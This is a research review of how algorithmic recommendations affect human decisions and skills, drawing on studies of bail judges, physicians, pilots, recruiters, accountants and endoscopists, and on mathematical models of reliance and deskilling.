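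Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that for most judges, the information only they have isn't valuable, although the model treats it as valuable. They examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They responded to the recommendations, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detention. But they overruled the recommendations in 18% of cases, including 54% of those in which the algorithm recommended detention.

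Lenient judges release riskier people, so it would be unfair to compare judges only by how many of the people they released got into trouble. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. This comparison depends on how the people a judge detained would have behaved, which nobody can observe. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate their behavior from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

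They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overruling it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

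So a person who often rejects recommendations is not necessarily using good judgment. Most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes, at least by the legal standard for bail, if they had followed the algorithm more closely. The study can't show whether their judgment had always been poor or had worsened over time, because the city had been giving its judges recommendations since the mid-2000s and there was no comparable group of judges who had worked without them.

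### Physicians who adapt the advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes an experiment that came close to testing whether doctors do badly when recommendations are poor. The doctors did not do badly, although one would expect them to if recommendations discourage thinking.

In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six difficult cases adapted from real patients. Each case had 14 to 16 options, most of which combined an amount of fluid with a decision about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's output. One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without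 AI.

On the records of 6,928 past patients, the AI's choices appeared better overall than those of the doctors who had treated them. This advantage disappeared for patients who had many abnormal signs or whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers deliberately chose such cases because doctors most want help with them.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Estimated rate if they had always followed the advice |
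|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. But no format was significantly better or worse than no advice. The gap between 56.3% with a recommendation and 47.1% with no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations improved decisions. It is better evidence that the recommendations, most of which were poor, did little harm.

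The researchers' explanation is *advice adaptation*, moving towards a recommendation without accepting all of it. A physician who disagrees with the suggested treatment reassesses the patient and may then accept the suggested amount of fluid but change the vasopressors. To measure this, the researchers counted a plan as "adjacent" if it matched the AI's suggestion in one respect and was one step away in the other. When the single recommendation was good, physicians chose adjacent plans less often than they did without AI (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), though this difference was not significant by itself. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

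Some physicians said they had used it this way. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One compared it to having someone watch and judge the decision. A few of those who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. The researchers infer that simple advice leaves more attention for the patient, which is plausible, but seven comments are weak evidence.

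Many physicians also simply followed the advice. The share who chose exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% without AI to 26.8% with it, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. The benefit of adapting poor advice depends on how close the right treatment is to the recommended one. In these six cases, the right treatment was often one step away from a bad recommendation. Where the two are very different, moving part of the way towards the recommendation would make the decision worse.

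This doesn't simply contradict the crisis-hotline experiment, because Adam and colleagues measured how far people followed the AI, whereas the sepsis researchers mainly measured how good the resulting decisions were. In both experiments, people were more likely to choose an action when the AI named it. Whether that does harm depends on how good the advice is and what people add to it.

No physician in the sepsis experiment saw a pure description, such as the predicted risk of death under each treatment. The experiment compared stronger recommendations with weaker ones, and even the warnings influenced choices. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. A descriptive display might have done better or worse than any of the displays tested.

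Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, did include a descriptive display. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers to decide whether injured patients in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the findings, and participants had to finish no later than 30 seconds after it stopped. The descriptive display organised the findings as they came in. A second display did the same and, when the recording ended, added a predicted risk and a recommendation. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct.

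The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the fuller display as with no AI, a significant difference. With the organised findings alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not significant. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, p = 0.15), so these results don't establish that the recommendation made the difference. Because the fuller display added both a probability and a recommendation, even a clear difference would not have shown which of them helped.

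In 134 of the 408 decisions that should have included a recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before it arrived. Correct recommendations led participants to change a wrong answer to a right one 15 times, and incorrect ones led them to change a right answer to a wrong one twice. An emergency physician said that a recommendation they disagreed with was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Others worried that ignoring one could cause legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them, the kind of penalty McLaughlin and Spiess include in their model.

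### When the machine is wrong or stops

Engineers have studied the effects of automation failures for much longer than doctors have, and some of their experiments compare a machine that diagnoses a problem with one that also recommends what to do.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This tendency, called automation bias, was stronger with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar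 pattern in a military command task, where wrong advice harmed performance most when the aid recommended one specific decision.

Manzey and colleagues then ran their own experiment and found no such difference. Fifty-six engineering students, in four groups of 14, looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system and repaired its faults. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, the third had one that also recommended what to do, and the fourth had one that also carried out the recommended steps once the student agreed.

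Near the end, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Six students followed it in the group with diagnoses only, seven in the group with recommendations, and five in the group whose aid also acted. Only one student without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Having any aid made a large difference, but recommending an action had no detectable effect, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate one. All three aids displayed the wrong diagnosis, so a description was enough to mislead people.

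Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so failing to check was not the main problem. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error, and some may have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

The experiment also tested how students performed once the aids were removed. Each student worked without an aid for 40 minutes, then with one for two hours (except in the group that had none), and then without one for another 40 minutes. Students whose aid had diagnosed faults or recommended actions kept the oxygen level in range better at the end than at the beginning, presumably because of the extra practice. Only those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. This effect was weak, appearing on one measure out of three and only when the researchers combined the other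 two aided groups. It tentatively suggests that the decline came from no longer doing the task by hand rather than from receiving recommendations.

Two hours is too short to measure a lasting loss of skill. The students may just have needed a few minutes to get used to working by hand again. The other experiments here were also too short. The typical physician in the sepsis experiment, for example, finished in 18 minutes. The bail studies cover years, but neither tested how well judges decided once the recommendations were gone.

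A meta-analysis from 2014 covered 18 experiments, including these. For each one, it ranked the aids by degree of automation and by people's results with them, treating results as tied if they didn't differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with better results and −1 if it always goes with worse ones. The average was 0.51 while the automation was working and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. More automation also went with somewhat less awareness of what was happening (−0.29) and somewhat less workload (−0.24).

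Six of the experiments compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected an action. In these, the average was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure when a system goes from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is the boundary between descriptive and prescriptive algorithms. They suggested that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation and so can take over more easily.

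The figure of −0.90 would be the most direct evidence that recommendations are worse for people than descriptions, but it comes from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group, because the other four didn't test how people worked by hand after a breakdown. One of the two was the spacecraft experiment with 56 students, in which the group that received recommendations did no worse than the group that received only diagnoses. That experiment counts as evidence for the boundary only because the third aid, which carried out the actions, caused some trouble. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a proper test.

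Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object more broadly that most of the 18 experiments used students doing simple laboratory tasks, and only four used anyone else. When they compared these four with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator, the pattern largely disappeared. While the automation was working, more of it was associated with better performance in one of these five studies, worse performance in another, and no significant difference in the other three. The nuclear operators were more aware of what was happening when their procedures were more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the degree of automation may predict how students do on a task they learned that day, but not how professionals run a complex plant.

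They were responding to David Kaber, another human factors researcher, who had acknowledged that the results were inconsistent but defended the framework as useful to designers and the best available. He wanted researchers to make it more detailed. His arguments support further work on the framework but give no reason to trust its predictions.

A better reply to the objection is that "no significant difference" often means only that a study was too small to find one. Also, only one of the five studies that Jamieson and Skraaning compare, a study of air traffic controllers, tested manual work after a breakdown. The comparison includes Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, but only the pilots' performance when the aids were working properly. It leaves out the finding that wrong recommendations hurt these professionals' performance more than wrong reports about the ice did.

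## How repeated reliance can become dependence

A doctor who follows an algorithm's recommendation once loses one chance to choose for herself, which hardly matters. Dependence would have to come from following recommendations repeatedly, a habit that could plausibly strengthen itself.

Suppose a doctor picks the best treatment for 70 out of 100 feverish patients, and her hospital installs software that picks it for 80. The recommendations usually turn out well, so she follows more of them. Because she expects them to be right, she puts less effort into working out her own answer and gets less practice. After a few years, she would pick the best treatment for only 60 patients without the software. The software hasn't improved, but the gap between them has grown from 10 patients to 20, so she has more reason to follow it than before.

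People also follow recommendations for other reasons, such as fear of blame. But this loop can occur without outside pressure, and each decision to rely on the software can be sensible at the time. The evidence for the loop comes mainly from experiments that each test one or two of its steps.

### Better advice and less effort

In a model by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a person skips checking when the advice is good enough. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application carefully always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces this value by 0.1. Checking is then worth 0.9. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it blindly is worth only 0.75, so she checks and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, following it is worth 0.95, so she reasonably doesn't check, and 5% of her decisions are wrong, which is more than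 with the less accurate AI.

Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. The job required mathematical ability, and the applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested it, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the table shows his estimates for the other 32.

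| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters relied more on better advice, as the loop requires. Those with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. The difference seems to come from the weaker AI making recruiters look harder, rather than the better one making them careless.

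Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a worse AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a 10-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline significant (p = 0.06). If nobody had overruled the 85% AI, it would have beaten both groups by about 10 percentage points, which implies that most of the recruiters' departures from its advice were mistakes.

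In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters without AI, though not significantly. Dell'Acqua never tested the recruiters with AI afterwards with it switched off. Popular accounts have gone further than these results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick says that the recruiters with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment" and did worse than those without AI.

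### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised online experiments with American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked with a chatbot that already had each fraction problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question.

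The table compares people who had used the chatbot with people who never had it. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: with AI earlier / never | d | Skipped: with AI earlier / never | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
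| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

All these differences are significant except the one for skipping in the second fractions experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the chatbot. The AI group therefore kept weak participants who would have been excluded from the other group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The drop in the share of problems solved was then less than half as large, at about 6 percentage points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

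How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like those who never had the chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the first test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

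People who copied answers may have done worse because they had practised less than the others, and they may also have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. This would be another way that reliance leads to more reliance, because people who give up sooner also get less practice when the tool is off.

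Calling this de-skilling would be a mistake. The final questions came immediately after participants lost access to the chatbot, so the effect might have worn off within an hour. Participants also had little reason to struggle with a hard problem because their pay didn't depend on correct answers, whereas a doctor has a patient to think about. And copying a finished solution hands over the whole task, unlike comparing a recommendation with one's own view.

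### Whether people notice

A doctor who noticed a skill fading could start practising it again, but while she uses the software she sees only how well she does with its help. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of an accounting firm, found that both workers and managers can fail to acknowledge skill loss. In its account, growing reliance made people complacent, so they became less attentive to what they were doing, to keeping up their competence and to checking the software's output.

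A single case can't show how common this is, but *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes similar signs in a study of auditors by Dowling and Leech (2014). Junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because their firm's software made tasks so easy. Their senior colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without it.

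If the doctor doesn't notice that her skill has declined, she has one less reason to practise, but also one less reason to rely more on the software. Suppose she can now treat only 60 patients correctly but still believes she could treat 70. She then thinks the software would treat 10 more patients correctly than she would, the same gap as at the start. Her reliance will keep growing only if she realises that she has fallen further behind or follows the software more for some other reason, such as habit.

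### Two equations for the loop

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically. A person faces a long series of similar tasks, doing some herself and handing the rest to an AI. Her skill, s, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect performance. Her delegation, q, is the share of tasks she hands over, and a is the AI's skill. Someone with skill s has an average loss of (1 − s)² per task, so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a skill of 0.8 gives 0.04.

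Her skill changes according to

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − q)(1 − s) − Δqs].

The term (1 − q)(1 − s) represents learning. She practises on the tasks she keeps, and she learns faster when she has more left to learn. The term Δqs represents forgetting, which has strength Δ and grows with the share of tasks she hands over and the skill she has to lose. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

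Her delegation changes according to

rate of change of q = κq(1 − q) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

The square brackets contain her loss minus the AI's. She hands over more tasks while the AI outperforms her and fewer once she outperforms it, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

Suppose first that her employer fixes q. Her skill then settles where learning balances forgetting, at

s = (1 − q)/(1 − q + Δq).

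With a decay strength of 2, her skill settles at 0.67 if she delegates 20% of tasks and at 0.33 if she delegates half. She ends up less skilled than she would have been without the AI, but her skill doesn't collapse, and it settles at the same level however skilled she was at the start.

When she adjusts her own delegation, there are two stable outcomes. In one, she does everything herself and her skill reaches 1. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0. Between them is a tipping point where both rates of change are zero. Delegation stops changing only when she is exactly as good as the AI, so s = a. Putting this into the condition for steady skill gives

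q = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa).

In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay strength is 2, so the tipping point is at a skill of 0.5 with a third of tasks delegated. A person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of her tasks learns slightly faster than she forgets, so she overtakes the AI, delegates less and keeps improving. A person with the same skill who delegates 40% forgets slightly faster than he learns, so he falls behind the AI, delegates more and eventually loses all his skill.

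For people at other skill levels, the boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through the tipping point. It rises from no skill and no delegation to full skill and full delegation. People who delegate more than the curve's value at their skill level end up with no skill, and people who delegate less end up with full skill. Beginners can therefore delegate only a little without losing their skill, and experts can delegate much more, but anyone with less than full skill would eventually lose it all by delegating heavily enough.

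Someone can be on the wrong side of the boundary while still improving. With κ at its default value of 3, a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks improves to about 0.43. By then she is delegating nearly 40%, and her skill starts to fall. If she had checked her progress early, she would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely

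If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 1/9. The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegated 30% of her tasks was safe with the weaker AI. With the stronger one, she still improves at first, but the AI is much more skilled than she is, so she delegates more. Her delegation soon passes 1/3, the most she can delegate and still maintain a skill of 0.5, and her skill begins to fall.

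A better AI can make a person dependent in two ways. She has to learn more before she overtakes it, and she delegates more and more in the meantime. She also needs more practice to maintain the higher level of skill. At a skill level of 0.8, she can delegate no more than one task in nine without getting worse. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, at any level of human skill, improving the AI never raises the amount of delegation a person can start with and still avoid dependence. They also prove that for any starting point between the extremes, a sufficiently skilled AI leads to dependence.

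A person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 on each task, so handing some tasks to an AI with a loss of 0.25 immediately lowers her average loss. But the model implies that she would eventually have done better without the AI. A better AI can greatly delay the point at which this becomes true, because she would need longer to reach its level by practice alone.

### What if practice doesn't make perfect?

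The long-run loss depends on the model's strong assumption that anyone who works without AI eventually reaches a skill of 1, which is perfect. A person who keeps practising must therefore eventually outperform any imperfect AI. In reality, people's skill levels off before it is perfect. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, which suggests that many professionals' skill levels off below the algorithm's.

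Suppose a doctor's skill can never exceed 0.7, however much she practises, and the AI's skill is 0.8. Replacing (1 − s) with (0.7 − s) in the learning term represents this limit. Whatever her starting skill below 0.7, she never overtakes the AI, so she delegates more and more until she delegates everything and loses her skill. The model no longer has a high-skill outcome.

But her results are better than they would have been without AI, because the AI's loss is 0.04 per task and hers would have been 0.09 at best. The harm comes only when she has to work alone. If she has no skill left by then, her loss is 1 on each such task, and relying on the AI becomes worse overall once it is unavailable for more than about 5% of tasks. Whether dependence is bad therefore depends on how often the AI is unavailable and whether anyone needs her skill for something else, such as checking the AI's work.

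The model also assumes that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption in a variant where studying the AI's answers pulls a person's skill towards the AI's. If β is the strength of this pull, a person who delegates everything ends up with a skill of βa/(β + Δ) instead of 0. With a = 0.8, Δ = 2 and β = 1, that is about 0.27. Her skill stays below the AI's as long as there is any forgetting. The same pull reduces the skill of a person who is already better than the AI.

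Two stable outcomes also appeared in the other variants tested, including one with two separate skills and one in which a skilled user gets better results from the AI. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one exact formula, but these results don't show that people behave this way, because all the variants assume that reliance follows performance and that disuse erodes skill.

Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to human data, and they present it as a description of general patterns. A figure such as 1/3 therefore follows from the chosen equations, and a hospital cannot use it to decide how much its doctors can safely delegate. To explain how one could estimate the parameters, they use invented data on someone whose delegation rises from 20% to 38% while her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A real test would need to give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because people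 who choose which tasks to keep may keep the easy ones. If early reliance made no difference to the later skill of people who started out equally good, that would be evidence against the model.

Even with such data, it might be hard to say how much a doctor delegates. In the model, she either does a task alone or hands it over completely, but a real doctor may work out her own answer first and so stay in practice. The loss of skill depends on how often she doesn't think a case through, which can be much less often than she follows the advice. The equations also don't distinguish recommendations from flags, so they can't show which does more harm to skill.

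### An older theory from accounting

Accounting researchers described much of this process before modern AI. In 1998, Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, partly to explain why large professional firms had almost completely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. Expert systems were programs that gave advice based on specialists' knowledge.

According to the theory, inexperienced people rely on such systems most. Experienced people rely on them when the task is complex, they know the system well, and it reasons much as they do. A system that matches an expert's knowledge should help her make better decisions, but a novice who uses it risks making worse ones because she can't tell whether its output is reasonable. The theory predicts that long-term use will de-skill the people in a profession and slow the growth of the profession's knowledge.

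Sutton and colleagues later argued that this can become a loop. Experts who can choose when to engage with a system engage less and less, and these "skill layoffs" bring them closer to novices, who rely on such systems most. Huang and Vishnoi's model is similar, but in it a person's reliance grows because she compares her results with the machine's, rather than because she has become less expert.

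Some evidence supports parts of the theory. Sutton and colleagues cite a study by Goddard and others (2014) in which physicians abandoned their own diagnoses when the system did not propose them. In 5.2% of all cases, they abandoned a correct diagnosis. More experienced physicians were less affected, as the theory predicts. But the finding concerns single decisions, and judging the system's net effect would also require knowing how many wrong diagnoses it led physicians to abandon.

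The theory's main weakness is that its propositions give the direction of an effect but not its size. "Continued use causes de-skilling" would be true whether skill fell by 1% or by half. The theory also has no tipping point separating people at risk from people who are safe. Its advantage is that it covers things the equations leave out, such as whether the user understands how the system reasons.

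### Distrust as a brake

The loop can start only if people respond to a tool's good results by using it more, and often they don't. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Similarly, one group of Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it in about 15% of cases.

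In Huang and Vishnoi's model, distrusting an AI has the same effect on delegation as using a weaker one. If the AI's skill is 0.8 but a person believes it is 0.5, the tipping point rises from a delegation of 1/9 to 1/3. She can start out delegating more without losing her skill, because she will cut back sooner.

But this also leads her to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. However, it counted every rejection of correct advice as aversion, even when people had simply reached a different answer. Dell'Acqua's model implies that aversion never makes decisions worse, but only because it assumes that a person who checks always gets the right answer.

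Later research suggests that distrust of algorithms, which can limit reliance on them, is weakest among the people who need it most. According to Sutton and colleagues, Logg and others (2019) found in a series of experiments that most people preferred advice from an algorithm, while experienced professionals did not. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes that aversion is often stronger among experts. This distrust may protect experts, who have the most skill to lose. Beginners trust algorithms more, but in Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegating is riskiest for them.

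Aversion to algorithms can also fade with use. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by Filiz and others (2021) with an algorithm that predicted whether share prices would rise or fall with 70% accuracy. Over repeated rounds, participants learned that it outperformed them and quickly adopted it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other objections, including the beliefs that algorithms ignore individual circumstances and are hard to understand. These may last longer because they don't depend on seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

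Designers can also weaken people's aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting a doctor adjust a recommended dose might make her rely on the software more. It might also keep her thinking about the dose, since the physicians in the sepsis experiment seem to have kept thinking when they adapted poor advice.

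A tool's mistakes can reduce people's confidence in it only if people notice them. When a judge needlessly jails someone on an algorithm's advice, the mistake stays hidden, so she has no reason to trust the next recommendation less.

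## What happens to the skills of experienced professionals

A doctor who has treated feverish patients for twenty years knows how to choose a treatment, but she could lose some of that skill if she stops choosing treatments herself. How much she loses depends partly on how quickly skills fade without use. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, usually by teaching people a task such as typing and testing them again after a period without practice.

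### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies of this kind. It expressed each as Cohen's d, comparing people's scores after the break with their scores straight after training, so a negative d means people got worse. The overall average was −0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person scored lower after the break than about 83% of the group had at the end of training.

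| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses don't grow steadily with time. People who had gone one to three months without practice had lost less than people who had gone a week, probably because the studies of the two groups used different tasks. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. These figures are good evidence that unused skills fade, but not of how fast they fade.

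*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger and more recent meta-analysis, gives a better idea of how quickly skills fade. It covers 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats the length of the break as a continuous quantity. For each month without practice, people's accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations and their speed by about 0.06. They lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. All of these skills involved some physical movement, so the rates may not hold for a skill that is purely a matter of judgment.

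Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones, which they take to include problem solving and decision making. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found that people lost more on more mentally demanding tasks.

The two analyses disagree about whether people retain tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that they do, contrary to their own prediction, while the other analysis found the reverse. Arthur and colleagues suspect that their result reflects an imbalance in the data, because 85 of their 120 results for open-ended tasks concerned cognitive tasks, compared with 24 of 58 for fixed sequences. Choosing a treatment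 is a cognitive task, which suggests a substantial loss of skill. It is also open-ended, but that is weak evidence either way because the analyses disagree.

These rates don't apply directly to an experienced doctor. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where people practiced a task until they could only just do it and then stopped. Practice beyond that point, which psychologists call overlearning, seems to protect a skill, and a doctor with twenty years of experience has had a great deal of it. She also still gets some practice after her hospital installs software, because she continues to see patients and the software is sometimes off. According to the 2025 meta-analysis, occasional chances to perform a skill may slow its decay.

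Neither large analysis includes much about the perceptual skills people use to notice things. Arthur and colleagues explicitly left these skills for later work, but they are what the best-known studies of AI and de-skilling measure.

### Pilots and accountants

Airlines automated much of their pilots' work decades before hospitals began to use AI. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The researchers distinguished the physical skill of flying by hand from the thinking it requires.

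The pilots' physical skills mostly held up. Even those who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. This fits the meta-analyses, in which cognitive skills fade more than physical ones.

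Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Perhaps the attentive pilots stayed in practice by working out where they were and what should happen next. Or perhaps the weaker pilots were more prone to daydreaming. The study had no results from before these pilots began to use automation, so it can't show how much of their weakness was lost skill. It is also an imperfect guide to algorithms that only recommend, because a flight computer carries out the next step as well as choosing it.

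Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system continuously for more than a decade. When their firm withdrew the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

The loss could stay hidden for so long because the software kept doing the tasks, so nobody had to attempt them by hand and make the mistakes that would have revealed it. A manager who looked only at the finished accounts couldn't have told whether anyone in the office still knew how to produce them. The kind of complacency that *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* describes would also have made people in the office less likely to check.

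The case shows that experienced people can lose a skill almost entirely, but it doesn't show how common this is. The skill had also gone almost unused for more than ten years. An accountant who had read the software's proposed entries each month and decided whether to accept them might have remembered far more.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well she does this is her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer.

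Detection software analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials that Spadaccini and colleagues describe, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7% without it. The trials did not test whether using the software changes how well doctors search when it is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure that change. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, using it on some days and not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced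 with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change so that the doctors could get used to the software.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and the examining doctor, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

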